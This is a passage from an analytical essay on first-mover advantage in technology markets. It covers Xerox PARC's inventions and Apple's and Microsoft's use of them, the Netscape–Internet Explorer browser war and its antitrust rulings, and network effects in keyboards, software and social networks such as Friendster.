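| Laser printing | 1972 | High-speed printer, 1977 | Hewlett-Packard, Canon |
| Graphical interface | 1973 | Star workstation, 1981 | Apple, Microsoft |
| Ethernet | By 1975 | Networked office system, 1979 | 3Com, SynOptics |
| Interpress, a language for describing pages to printers | By 1982 | Part of Xerox's printing systems | Adobe |

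### The invention that paid for the laboratory

Xerox nearly missed laser printing too. In 1972 a government laboratory invited bids for five laser printers, and a Xerox executive refused to bid because the company might have lost $150,000 over the life of the contract. Two years later a Xerox committee was leaning towards a different printing technology. Jack Goldman, the head of research, flew two vice presidents to California to see the laser printer working and got them back in time for the committee's meeting, where it chose the laser printer. Xerox then insisted on waiting for a new copier model to build it on. By the time its printer went on sale in 1977, IBM was already delivering one.

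*IEEE Spectrum* reports that, despite the delay, profits from the laser printer repaid everything Xerox had spent on PARC in its first ten years, with interest. According to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*, some of the laboratory's ideas brought the company billions of dollars in sales.

The laser printer suited Xerox because it was much like a copier. Large organisations bought both, the same kind of sales force and technicians could sell and repair both, and Xerox made its money from high-volume printing and copying. Xerox did less well with small printers. Hewlett-Packard's LaserJet, built around a Canon printing mechanism, opened the market for desktop machines in 1984.

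### From the Alto to Windows

PARC proposed a mass-produced version of the Alto, and Xerox turned it down on August 18, 1976. Jef Raskin, who had friends at PARC and was starting the Macintosh project at Apple, later urged Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs to see the laboratory's work. Xerox wanted shares in Apple, which was preparing to go public. According to a column at ArcaMax, Jobs offered in April 1979 to let Xerox invest in return for access to PARC.

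Xerox paid $1 million for the right to buy 100,000 Apple shares, according to the Raskin Center's *The Xerox PARC Visit*. By December 1980, when Apple went public at $22 a share, stock splits had multiplied the holding, which was then worth about $17.6 million. Xerox may have hoped for more than a profit on the shares. According to the website Mac History, it worried that it could not build computers cheaply and saw Apple as a possible manufacturer.

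Apple staff visited PARC twice in 1979, and Jobs was on the second visit. The first group saw mostly things that were already public. Before the second demonstration, PARC researcher Adele Goldberg refused to show Apple the graphical programming system Smalltalk because she expected Apple to take the ideas. Xerox's management overruled her. Living Computers points out that the visitors took away no code or hardware. Xerox did license Smalltalk to Apple in June 1981, for a joint project to run it on an Apple machine.

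Accounts differ on how much the visit changed. According to the Computer History Museum's *Apple@50 Timeline*, Jobs decided during the visit that the Lisa, a business computer Apple was developing, must have a graphical interface. The museum's page on PARC describes the visit as reinforcing work already under way. The second account fits the documents better. Stanford University's *The Xerox PARC Visit* cites plans from the autumn of 1979 in which the Macintosh already had a graphical screen and a pointing device, and the Lisa was moving toward the same features.

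Apple still benefited, because its engineers learned that problems they had thought intractable could be solved. A follower that knows a design works can stop debating whether to try it, but it still has to do the engineering, as Apple did when it wrote the Lisa's interface from scratch.

| Product | Launched | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox Star | April 1981 | $16,995, or over $100,000 for three users with a network and printer |
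| Apple Lisa | January 1983 | $9,995 |
| Apple Macintosh | January 1984 | $2,495 |
| Microsoft Windows 1.0 | November 1985 | $99, for people who already had a suitable PC |

Xerox was the product pioneer by a wide margin, and it has a good claim to be the market pioneer as well because of the Star. But it used up most of its head start before it had anything to sell. The Star came out eight years after the first Alto, and the Lisa followed only 21 months later.

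The Lisa failed as well, because it was expensive and slow. The Macintosh, which offered a similar interface for a quarter of the price, lasted. Windows sold poorly until version 3.0 in 1990, then took most of the market because it ran on the PCs that businesses already owned.

### How else the knowledge left

PARC showed its work to many people besides Apple. About 2,000 people saw the Alto in 1975 alone, according to Stanford University. Adam Osborne reportedly toured PARC when pictures of its portable computer, the Notetaker, were on display, and launched his own portable about nine months later. In 1971, security was relaxed enough that a visitor from Stanford sat through a PARC staff meeting and suggested to Goldman how the laboratory should report its results.

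Some ideas spread more widely through publication than they could have through visits. Lynn Conway of PARC and Carver Mead of Caltech used Altos and laser printers to produce a textbook on a simpler way of designing chips. By 1985 more than 100 universities were teaching their method.

The most useful knowledge probably left PARC with its employees, who could build things as well as describe them. Larry Tesler, who had worked on making PARC's software easier to use, left for Apple in 1980. He decided to leave after telling Robert Taylor, a PARC manager, that there were talented engineers outside PARC, including at Apple. Taylor told him to hire them, and Tesler replied that there were hundreds. Charles Simonyi left in 1981 for Microsoft, where he took charge of developing applications. Thacker and Butler Lampson, two of the Alto's designers, had worked under Taylor and later followed him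 to Digital Equipment Corporation.

### What the law protected

Copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, such as the artwork on a screen, but not the idea itself. It therefore gave Apple little protection when the company tried to stop Microsoft.

In 1985 Apple threatened to sue Microsoft over Windows and Digital Research over a similar product. Byte's *Of Mice, Menus, and Lawyers* (1989) reports that both companies settled. Apple licensed Microsoft to use the visual displays in Windows 1.0, which Microsoft acknowledged came from the Lisa and Macintosh. In return, Apple could use any new displays Microsoft created in the next five years, and Microsoft promised to improve Word for the Macintosh and delay a version of its Excel spreadsheet for IBM-compatible computers. Apple's first draft would have limited the licence to the features in Windows 1.0, but Microsoft rejected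 that wording and Apple signed an agreement without the limit.

Later versions of Windows had overlapping windows and looked more like the Macintosh, so Apple sued in March 1988. It listed 189 similarities, and in July 1989 a judge ruled that the licence covered all but 10 of them, according to The Seattle Times' *Apple-Microsoft Lawsuit Fizzles To A Close* (1993).

Apple also lost on appeal. In *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp*, Judge Pamela Rymer (1994) explained that a court should first set aside everything the licence allows, which here was more than 90 percent of the disputed features in Windows. It should then exclude basic ideas, such as using menus or moving icons to give commands, and anything that can hardly be done another way, such as drawing a document as a page. So little remained that Microsoft would have infringed only by making a virtually identical copy. Rymer added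 that Apple could not have "patent-like protection for the idea of a graphical user interface", and that the idea of a screen resembling a desktop had come from Xerox.

The licence decided so much of the case that the outcome is a poor guide to what copyright alone would have protected. Apple might have done better if it had never signed the licence, but it still could not have owned the general idea of windows and menus.

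Xerox sued Apple in December 1989 and asked for $150 million. An Apple spokeswoman said Xerox was trying to copyright an idea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xerox Sues Apple Over Graphics Software*. Xerox asked the court to declare that it owned the Star's features and to cancel Apple's copyright registrations for the Lisa and Macintosh, but it did not accuse Apple of infringing its copyright in the Star. That may be partly because copyright owners have three years to sue for infringement, and the Lisa was by then almost seven years old.

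In *Xerox Corp. v. Apple Computer, Inc* (1990), Judge Vaughn Walker found that the court had no power to cancel the registrations. He also saw no real dispute about ownership, because Apple had not threatened Xerox or its licensees. Xerox gave up its last claim that May to appeal sooner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Dismisses Xerox's Suit Against Apple* (1990). The court therefore never decided whether Apple had copied the Star.

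Walker also remarked that people who come up with ideas the law does not protect have to profit by being the first or most innovative sellers of products that use them. So Xerox could rely on little except a first-mover advantage for the graphical interface, and it entered the market late.

Patents gave stronger protection, but the validity of software patents was doubtful in the United States until a Supreme Court decision in 1981. Xerox did hold four strong patents on Ethernet and licensed them to one of the inventors for $1,000.

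### The companies that left Xerox

That inventor was Robert Metcalfe, who left PARC in January 1979 and founded 3Com. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) argues that the cheap licence was deliberate. Xerox wanted to connect its printers and workstations to Digital Equipment's computers, so it needed Ethernet to become a common standard. It gave little thought to what else the network might be worth.

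Henry Chesbrough identified 35 companies, including 3Com, that took technology out of Xerox's laboratories over about 20 years from 1979. He and Rosenbloom examined six of them. In June 2000, 3Com had a market value of $17 billion and Adobe, also founded by people who had left Xerox, had one of over $15 billion. Together they were worth nearly two and a half times as much as Xerox, which was worth about $13 billion.

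The comparison exaggerates what Xerox gave up. June 2000 was close to the peak of the internet boom, and 3Com still owned most of Palm, a maker of handheld computers that it had acquired. Much of 3Com's value had nothing to do with Ethernet. The founders had also spent up to two decades building businesses that Xerox would probably have run differently.

Xerox sold complete systems of its own design through its own sales force, while 3Com sold network cards for IBM PCs through independent dealers. Metcalfe had learned about other suppliers in this market by compiling a directory of network vendors with his wife.

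Adobe's founders, John Warnock and Charles Geschke, had worked on Interpress at PARC. They argued for more than a year that Xerox should make it an open standard, but the head of the printing division could not see how Xerox would earn anything by giving it away. Warnock and Geschke left Xerox and at first planned to sell whole publishing systems, much as Xerox would have done. Jobs told them Apple wanted only the software. They refused, but he came back and asked for a licence. Licensing their page language, PostScript, became Adobe's business.

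SynOptics also changed its plans. It had intended to install fibre-optic networks, then found it could run Ethernet over copper wires that IBM's customers already had. Metaphor, which made software for searching company databases, kept Xerox's approach and sold its programs with its own hardware. IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in. LiveWorks, a maker of electronic whiteboards, hardly changed its approach either, and closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars.

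Chesbrough and Rosenbloom conclude that the successful companies found business models unlike Xerox's, while the failures barely looked for one. They offer this as a hypothesis, and six hand-picked cases can't support much more. Metaphor's co-founder David Liddle told them that in 1982 there were no standards to build on, so a company had to make the entire system. Adobe's early plans suggest that this view was common, though Adobe found a way around the problem.

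Documentum, the sixth company, succeeded without leaving all of Xerox's methods behind. It made document management software that worked with customers' existing equipment, but sold much of it through Xerox's sales force. Xerox owned more than 30 percent of the company when it went public in 1996, a stake worth about $100 million after the first day of trading.

However, keeping a spin-off close can limit its freedom to experiment. Chesbrough argues in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* that a new company with an uncertain technology needs this freedom, which can conflict with its parent's wish to coordinate it with existing businesses.

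### Why Xerox profited from one invention and not the others

Weak legal protection helps explain how Apple and Microsoft could use the graphical interface, but not what happened to Ethernet, which Xerox had patented. Poor management cannot be the whole explanation either, because the company that turned down the Alto also built the laser printer business, although its managers were slow in both cases. PARC had no organisation for turning prototypes into products until 1976, and Tesler spent a year carrying the Notetaker around the country to show it to executives, who never met and agreed on it.

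The complementary assets that Teece emphasised explain more. Xerox already had most of what it needed to sell large printers. To sell personal computers, it needed cheap manufacturing, dealers and outside programmers, but the Star had none of these. Customers could not run other companies' software on it.

Price mattered at least as much for the interface. Apple had cheap manufacturing and dealers when it launched the Lisa, but the Lisa still failed at $9,995. It is therefore doubtful that a mass-produced Alto would have sold widely in the late 1970s, when the necessary hardware cost more. The technology was early in that sense, which makes Xerox's refusal in 1976 easier to defend than it looks. But Xerox waited and then launched an expensive machine, whereas starting in 1976 would have given it several years to learn how to make one more cheaply.

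Because Xerox handled several inventions from PARC, comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between firms. The comparison suggests that an inventor is more likely to profit when it can sell the new product in much the same way as its old one. It cannot show how often inventors lose out, because PARC is famous for the fortunes that others made from its work. Estimating that would require a list of corporate inventions drawn up before anyone knew which ones would be valuable.

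## Who controls distribution: Netscape and Internet Explorer

Microsoft entered the browser market in 1995 with Internet Explorer, which was late and poor, but the company also made Windows, the operating system on nearly every new PC. At the start of 1996, Netscape's Navigator had more than 80 percent of browser use. Less than three years later, Internet Explorer had an equal share. Economists disagree about whether Microsoft won because it controlled distribution or because its browser became better.

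The contest is unusually well documented because the US government sued Microsoft over it in 1998. Most of the dates and figures below come from the *Findings of Fact* that Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued in 1999 after a 76-day trial.

### Netscape was a follower too

Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first web browser in 1990 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Mosaic, released in 1993 by a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, made the web popular. The next year, Jim Clark founded Netscape with Marc Andreessen, who had co-written Mosaic, and they hired several of its other programmers. The team wrote new code but already knew what people liked about Mosaic and what was wrong with it.

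Netscape released Navigator on December 15, 1994, and it soon had far more users than any other browser. In the terms used for mainframes, Netscape was a fast follower that became the early leader, although Suarez and Lanzolla use it as an example of a pioneer. Microsoft followed Mosaic even more directly, building the first Internet Explorer from Mosaic code licensed from Spyglass.

### Microsoft changes course

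In the autumn of 1994, Microsoft planned to include basic software for connecting to the internet in Windows 95, but no browser. Five or six people were working on a browser in early 1995, and as late as June the company planned to sell it in a separate add-on package. By then its chief executive, Bill Gates, was worried about Netscape. In a May memo to his executives, which the US Department of Justice later quoted in court, he called Netscape's browser "dominant, with 70% usage share".

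Gates was mainly worried about Windows. Software companies wrote programs for Windows because most people had it, and people bought it because most programs ran on it. A program written for Navigator would run on any of the more than 15 operating systems that Navigator supported. If enough such programs appeared, customers could choose a different operating system without giving anything up. This threat was still distant, because Windows 98 offered programmers nearly 10,000 ready-made functions, while Navigator and Java, a programming system that Netscape distributed with it, offered fewer than 1,000 combined.

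In June 1995 Microsoft offered Netscape technical help if it would leave the basic browser for Windows 95 to Microsoft and build other software on top of it. Netscape declined, and then had to wait until late October for technical information it needed to finish its own Windows 95 browser, which missed most of the Christmas season.

Microsoft went on to spend more than $100 million a year on Internet Explorer, and by 1999 over 1,000 people were developing it.

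| Internet Explorer | Released | Compared with Navigator | Share of browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | July 1995 | Clearly worse | About 5% in January 1996 |
| Version 3.0 | August 1996 | Nearly as good, and equal according to some reviewers | 20% in January 1997 |
| Version 4.0 | September 1997 | Reviewers split about evenly | 49% in August 1998 |

The last two shares come from AdKnowledge, a company that recorded which browsers loaded the advertisements it delivered. In its data, Navigator's share fell from 75 to 56 percent over the first three quarters of 1997. Microsoft disputed such figures. Its economic witness was Richard Schmalensee, who had explained in 1982 why satisfied buyers stay with a pioneer. He preferred a survey in which Navigator's share stayed at about 55 percent over the same period, while Internet Explorer gained from smaller browsers. Jackson gave the survey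 no weight, because many respondents had misunderstood its questions and because Microsoft's own executives believed that Navigator had once had over 80 percent.

Navigator kept gaining users even as it lost market share. By one estimate, its users in the United States grew from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million in December 1998. If those were about 80 percent and 50 percent of all users, the total grew from roughly 19 million to 66 million. About seven in ten people browsing the web at the end of 1998 would then have started within the previous two years or so. Microsoft could therefore catch up mostly by winning newcomers. In the second half of 1997, 57 percent of new users had Internet Explorer and 39 percent had Navigator.

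### Four ways to reach the user

Microsoft first competed on price. Netscape earned much of its revenue from browser licences, but Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away to everyone, including internet providers and Apple. In January 1998, Netscape had to make Navigator free as well. Microsoft could cover its costs with income from Windows, while Netscape lost revenue it needed to improve and distribute its browser.

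Microsoft also refused to supply Windows 95 or 98 without Internet Explorer, apart from a few months in 1997. From August 1996 it mixed browsing code into files that Windows needed, so that deleting those files would cripple the computer. Windows 98 had no option to uninstall the browser, and sometimes opened it even for people who had chosen Navigator as their default. But a PC could hold two browsers, and demand for Navigator remained higher than for Internet Explorer well into 1998.

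That made Microsoft's licence terms for computer makers important. Compaq, the largest seller of Windows PCs, replaced the Internet Explorer icon on the desktop of its Presario computers with one for an internet provider that used Navigator. On May 31, 1996, Microsoft wrote that it intended to end Compaq's Windows licence, and Compaq restored the icon in June. New licence terms stopped other manufacturers from removing Microsoft's icons or changing what customers saw when they first turned on a PC. Hewlett-Packard complained that the changes had led to more support calls and more returned computers, and told Microsoft that it would have chosen another supplier if it could.

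Manufacturers were still free to add a Navigator icon, but two browsers confused beginners, and three support calls could wipe out the profit on a PC. Microsoft also rewarded cooperation. It guaranteed Compaq lower Windows prices than any other manufacturer, while Gateway, which kept shipping Navigator, consistently paid more than its competitors. By January 1998, Navigator came with only four of the 60 product lines that Microsoft tracked at 15 large manufacturers.

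The other efficient way to reach users was through the companies that connected them to the internet. AOL was the largest, with close to five million subscribers. Its chairman, Steve Case, wanted a place on the Windows desktop. Gates resisted because AOL competed with Microsoft's online service, MSN, but he eventually agreed. Under an agreement of March 12, 1996, AOL built its software around Internet Explorer and limited other browsers to 15 percent of the copies it shipped. It could supply Navigator to subscribers who asked for it, but could not tell them that Navigator worked with AOL.

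In a second agreement that October, Microsoft agreed to pay AOL up to $2.1 million for moving existing subscribers to the new software, or about 40 cents for each of the 5.25 million subscribers targeted. AOL's place in Windows was probably worth far more to it, since it brought in about 970,000 new subscribers in the year to June 1998. The share of AOL's subscribers whose software included Internet Explorer rose from 34 percent in January 1997 to 92 percent a year later.

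Netscape had to rely mainly on downloads, which were slow and unreliable over a telephone line, and on discs sent by post or included in magazines. Fewer than 2 percent of the discs from such mass mailings led anyone to use the software.

In November 1998 AOL agreed to buy Netscape for $4.3 billion in shares. AOL's executives told their board that putting Navigator into AOL's software would shift the browser market from about 50–50 to 65–35 in Netscape's favour. AOL kept Internet Explorer anyway because it did not want to lose its place in Windows. Netscape had lost its lead, but it was hardly a failure for its owners, who received billions of dollars for a company less than five years old.

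### What the courts decided

In April 2000 Jackson ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, tried to monopolise browsers and tied Internet Explorer to Windows. In June he ordered the company to split in two. A year later, in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling on the Windows monopoly, reversed the ruling on browsers and sent the tying claim back for reconsideration under a more demanding test. It also cancelled the break-up, partly because Jackson had given reporters secret interviews. The appeal judges found no evidence of actual bias, and they relied on his findings of fact.

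| What Microsoft did | Ruling on appeal |
|---|---|
| Gave Internet Explorer away, and paid internet providers to sign up users | Lawful |
| Stopped manufacturers from removing icons or changing the start-up sequence | Illegal |
| Stopped manufacturers from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop | Lawful |
| Mixed browser and Windows code, and removed the option to uninstall | Illegal |
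| Overrode some users' choice of default browser | No liability: the government did not answer Microsoft's technical reasons |
| Made exclusive deals with internet providers | Illegal |

Microsoft (1999) had disputed that it kept Netscape from reaching customers, and on appeal the company argued that Netscape could still distribute Navigator in other ways. The judges replied that Microsoft had closed off the cost-efficient ones. Jackson had also cited studies showing that people were reluctant to change browsers, but the judges compared this to reluctance to switch brands of cereal and saw no proof that a dominant browser would be safe from new competitors.

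The ruling did not decide whether Netscape would have won a fair contest. The judges asked only whether Microsoft's conduct was reasonably capable of helping to preserve its monopoly, and they admitted that this test was "rather edentulous", or toothless. The government later stopped trying to break up Microsoft and agreed to a settlement that let computer makers hide Internet Explorer and feature other browsers.

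### Distribution or a better browser?

Bresnahan and Yin (2004), in *Standard Setting in Markets*, treat Navigator's defeat as a puzzle because the early leader in a market with network effects would be expected to become the standard. They measured the likely causes in a second paper, *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choices* (2005), which used data on browser use to study how quickly people took up new versions and what determined each brand's share. Both analyses compared the effect of technical progress, measured by the release of newer versions, with the effect of distributing browsers with new PCs.

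Distribution had a larger effect than technical progress. In an interview reproduced in *Channels vs. Superior Product* (2006), Yin said that it was twice as important, counting the restrictions on Netscape as part of distribution. This estimate may understate the importance of quality because releases are a rough measure of it. Version 3.0 of Internet Explorer, for example, improved on its predecessor far more than a minor update did.

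Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reached the opposite conclusion in their 1999 book *Winners, Losers & Microsoft*. They compared magazine reviews with market shares for several kinds of software and found that the best-reviewed product generally came to lead its market. According to a review by FEE, a free-market foundation, they argue that differences in quality can also explain Internet Explorer's gains against Navigator. They point out that many of Microsoft's programs succeeded first on the Macintosh, where owning Windows gave Microsoft no advantage. This is a good argument about Word and Excel but a weaker one about browsers, because Microsoft also worked hard to get Apple to install Internet Explorer on its computers.

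Whether quality or distribution decided the outcome, Internet Explorer may have had to become good before it could win, as Microsoft's managers believed at the time. If quality was decisive, Internet Explorer should have gained the most users after it became the better browser, and by similar amounts among different groups. If distribution was decisive, it should have gained the most wherever Microsoft controlled the channel.

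The timing of Internet Explorer's rise slightly favours distribution over quality as the explanation. The rise sped up after version 3.0, which was nearly as good as Navigator, and months before version 4.0 became the first version to win a significant number of reviews. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that a free browser of almost equal quality was already the better deal. But Navigator was also free by February 1998, when Microsoft concluded in an internal presentation that many customers considered the two browsers equal and had "no strong reason to switch".

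Differences between internet providers are much stronger evidence. Jackson used AdKnowledge's data to compare Internet Explorer's share among three groups of subscribers.

| Subscribers to | January 1997 | August 1998 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers with no restrictions from Microsoft | About 20% | About 30% | 10 |
| All providers | 22% | 49% | 27 |
| AOL and CompuServe, which had the strictest terms | 22% | 87% | 65 |

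All the subscribers in the table could get the same free browser, Internet Explorer, and new Windows PCs included it regardless of provider. Its 10-point gain at unrestricted providers therefore roughly measures the combined effect of better quality, being free and inclusion with Windows. Its gain at AOL and CompuServe was 55 points larger. Their subscribers were less technical than average and less likely to download an alternative, which may explain part of the difference. Still, Internet Explorer started with almost the same share in both groups, and it is hard to see how quality alone could have produced such a large difference.

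Distributors did care about quality. AOL wanted a browser it could build invisibly into its own software. Microsoft had one ready, while Netscape had only promised one. Case thought this might give Microsoft a technical edge, but he still insisted on a place for AOL in Windows. Microsoft probably needed to offer both the browser and the place in Windows to win AOL. Once the two browsers were about equally good, though, distribution affected which one people used far more than further improvements did.

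### Firefox and Chrome

Netscape published its browser's code in 1998, and the project that grew out of it released Firefox in November 2004. By then Internet Explorer accounted for more than 90 percent of browsing. In 2006 Firefox was still small, and its users were mostly technically minded. *Browser Wars Lessons* (2006) quotes an interview from that year in which Yin expected Firefox to stay out of the mainstream until company IT managers supported it. They were reluctant because most websites worked best with Internet Explorer. Microsoft had won its share largely through distribution, and that share now gave website owners a reason to design for its browser.

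This protection lasted only a few more years. Firefox had almost a third of browsing worldwide by the end of 2009, according to the web statistics firm StatCounter, and overtook Internet Explorer in Europe in December 2010. Google launched Chrome in September 2008, and StatCounter's figures show it passing Internet Explorer worldwide in May 2012. Internet Explorer still came with Windows at that point and had led for nearly 14 years.

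Microsoft let Internet Explorer fall behind, releasing version 6 in August 2001 and version 7 only in October 2006. It had built the browser largely to protect Windows. With Netscape beaten, it had little reason to keep improving a free product that made the web a better substitute for Windows programs. In *Schumpeterian competition and diseconomies of scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson argue that dominant firms often struggle in a new era because it is hard to run the old and new businesses in one organisation. Microsoft's response to the browser is one of their two main cases.

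Switching from the default browser had also become easier. Preinstalling a browser was valuable in the 1990s partly because it saved people a long download that might fail halfway. With broadband, the download took a minute or two.

People can stay with a default even when switching is easy. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with desktop internet users in the United States. When the researchers required Google users to choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, many never changed it back, apparently because they were not paying attention. Among Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, 33 percent preferred to keep using it. A default may therefore protect a product for a long time if nothing prompts people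 to try another one.

Google prompted people to try Chrome by advertising it on its search page, and it paid other companies to distribute it. Chrome's quality therefore only partly explains its success. According to *The rise of Chrome*, the shift away from Internet Explorer probably had both technical and marketing causes. Google also put Chrome on Android phones, where Windows gave Microsoft no advantage.

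Firefox is better evidence that a good product can overcome a rival's control of distribution, because it did not come installed on any operating system as widely used as Windows. It did have some help in Europe, where Microsoft began offering Windows users a choice of browsers in March 2010 to settle a competition case. Firefox later lost most of its market share as Chrome grew.

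## Whether users stay put: Friendster, MySpace and Facebook

Friendster and MySpace each led social networking in the United States and lost that lead within a few years, although an early leader in this field ought to be very hard to dislodge. People may stay on the network their friends use even if they like a new one better, because someone who joins the new one alone finds nobody there to talk to. Internet Explorer users could switch to Firefox without their friends, because a browser works much the same however many friends use it.

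### How a small lead could become permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how network effects can turn a small early lead into a lasting one. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagines two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of adopter who arrive one at a time in random order. One kind prefers A and the other prefers B, but both also value a technology more if more people have already adopted it:

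payoff = own liking for the technology + (value of each earlier adopter × number of earlier adopters)

Suppose fans of technology A get $20 of value from A and $13 from technology B before counting other users, and B's fans get the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds $2 to its value. At first, everyone picks their favourite. But once A has four more users than B, those users are worth $8 to the next person, which outweighs a B fan's $7 preference for B. From then on everybody chooses A, which Arthur calls lock-in. B locks in the same way if it gets four users ahead.

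If the two kinds of adopter are equally common, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, as if someone were tossing a coin. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix, analyses the contest as a random walk between two barriers. With the barriers at four users either way,

chance that A wins = (A's lead + 4) ÷ 8

The chance is 50 percent at the start and 75 percent if the first two people to arrive happen to be A fans.

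A better product can lose such a contest. If an improvement makes A worth $2 more to everyone, A needs a lead of only three users to lock in the market, while B needs a lead of five. A now wins five contests in eight, but B still wins the other three.

The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* cites Facebook's victory over MySpace as an example of a firm that gets ahead and then locks in the market, which is odd because MySpace was ahead first. Arthur's model assumes that adopters never leave, pick only one technology and care equally about every other user. Those assumptions are reasonable for a power company choosing a type of nuclear reactor, but not for a teenager with accounts on two websites.

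### Keyboards and spreadsheets

The most famous example of supposed lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists could use them. By the time August Dvorak patented a supposedly faster layout in 1936, few people had an incentive to switch. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) quotes David's claim that competition had pushed the industry into choosing a standard too early.

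Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. Much of the case for Dvorak's layout rested on a seriously flawed 1944 US Navy study that Dvorak apparently helped oversee. *The Dvorak Keyboard* describes a better-controlled test that Earle Strong ran for the US government in the 1950s, and the results did not support switching from QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters reply that Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

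QWERTY is a weak argument for going first, whoever is right about typing speed. Remington introduced the layout, but any typewriter maker could use it, so lock-in protected the layout rather than Remington.

In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) tested whether inferior products keep their lead in markets with network effects. They studied 19 markets for personal computer products and services, mostly software, in the 1980s and 1990s, and compared market shares with quality scores based on magazine reviews. Market leaders lasted only 3.8 years on average. In 34 cases one brand overtook another in market share, and in 30 of them the overtaking brand had recently become the better product or already was.

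| Overtaking | Became the better product | Took the larger market share |
|---|---|---|
| WordPerfect over WordStar | 1985 | 1989 |
| Quicken over Managing Your Money | 1988 | 1990 |
| Excel over Lotus | 1989 | 1993 |
| Word over WordPerfect | 1991 | 1993 |

Network effects seemed to slow this process without stopping it. Better products generally took longer to win in markets where people exchanged files, such as spreadsheets, than in personal finance software, where they rarely did. Tellis and colleagues even argue that network effects can help the better product. If some buyers judge quality for themselves and others copy their colleagues, some of the copiers will follow the well-informed buyers, and other buyers will then follow those copiers.

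Tellis and colleagues found that quality scores predicted later market shares and not the reverse, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply praising whatever was popular. A more serious objection is that switching was fairly easy in some of these markets. Spreadsheet programs could read each other's files, and Windows could run programs written for DOS, the system it replaced. The researchers also gave distribution little weight, though Bresnahan and Yin found that it mattered more than technical progress in browsers, one of the 19 markets. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, repeated the test on American video games from 1995 to 2007 and looked at how the two effects change over the life of a product generation.

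### Do network effects help pioneers survive?

*First In, First Out?* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) found, in data on 45 office products and consumer durables, that pioneers tended to survive for less time in markets with strong network effects. A likely reason is that a product whose value depends on other users is worth little when it has few of them, so the pioneer has to get through a long period of poor sales. Customers may also wait to see which standard will win.

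*First in, First out?* reports large exceptions. Stronger network effects went with longer survival when the product was radical or technologically intense, and large pioneers gained more from network effects than small ones did. However, network effects shortened the survival of established pioneers compared with that of newcomers.

Compatibility may explain some of the differences. Wang, Chen and Xie (2009), in *Survival in Markets with Network Effects*, also used data from 45 markets and found that a pioneer's chances of survival depend on network effects together with whether its product works with the previous generation and whether it works with competing products of its own generation.

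Compatibility with competitors determines who benefits from the network. If A and B were compatible in Arthur's model, each earlier adopter would add $2 to both, and A's lead would give it no advantage. Email works this way, since people can write to each other whichever provider they use. Members of one social network usually cannot write to members of another, so a large network should give its owner a good deal of protection from competitors.

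### From SixDegrees to Facebook

SixDegrees, which let people list their friends and browse their friends' lists, was the first well-known social network. It opened when fewer than one in five American households had internet access, so most people's friends were not on it.

| Site | Opened | Users | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SixDegrees | 1997 | About 3.5 million members | YouthStream, a media company, bought it for $125 million at the end of 1999 and closed it about a year later |
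| Friendster | 2002 | 117 million accounts by 2011 | It closed as a social network in 2011 |
| MySpace | 2003 | About 115 million visitors a month in early 2008 | News Corporation paid $580 million for its parent company in 2005 and sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011 |
| Facebook | 2004 | Almost 850 million a month by the end of 2011 | It had more than 3 billion users a month in 2025 |

The Facebook figures come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in an antitrust case.

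Friendster gained about three million members in its first year or so, and its servers could not keep up. Pages sometimes took 40 seconds to load. MySpace's founders had used Friendster and knew what its members complained about. MySpace let people decorate their pages and welcomed bands, who brought their fans. By 2004 Americans were leaving Friendster for MySpace.

MySpace initially looked like a good acquisition for News Corporation, Rupert Murdoch's media company. In 2006, by one measure, it became the most visited website in the United States. Facebook caught up with MySpace worldwide in the spring of 2008 and passed it in the United States a year later.

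News Corporation sold MySpace for about 6 percent of what it had paid for the parent company. That comparison overstates the loss, because Google had agreed in 2006 to pay News Corporation at least $900 million over several years for the right to supply search and advertising, mainly on MySpace, if traffic met certain targets.

### How Friendster unravelled

Friendster survived the loss of its American users by growing in South-East Asia, then collapsed there too. Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2013), in *Social Resilience in Online Communities*, studied the collapse using friend lists that the Internet Archive had copied just before the site closed. The copy contained 117 million accounts and nearly 2.6 billion links between them.

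Garcia and colleagues assume that people weigh the cost of using a site, in time and effort, against a benefit that depends on how many of their friends are still there:

a person stays if benefit per friend × number of friends > cost of using the site

If a site becomes slower or more awkward, each person needs more friends there to make it worthwhile. People with too few leave, and each departure reduces the number of friends that others have on the site.

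Suppose everyone needs at least three friends to stay. Ana, Ben, Cat and Dan are all friends with one another. Eve is friends with Ana, Ben and Fay, and Fay is friends only with Eve and Cat. Fay has too few friends, so she leaves. Eve then has only two, so she leaves as well, although she had enough at the start. Ana, Ben, Cat and Dan stay because each is still friends with the other three.

The researchers ran this elimination on the whole network, raising the number of friends required each time. Mathematicians call the group that remains a k-core, where k is the number required. The method reveals weaknesses that counting friends would not, because a person with hundreds of friends may still end up alone if most of those friends have few other reasons to stay.

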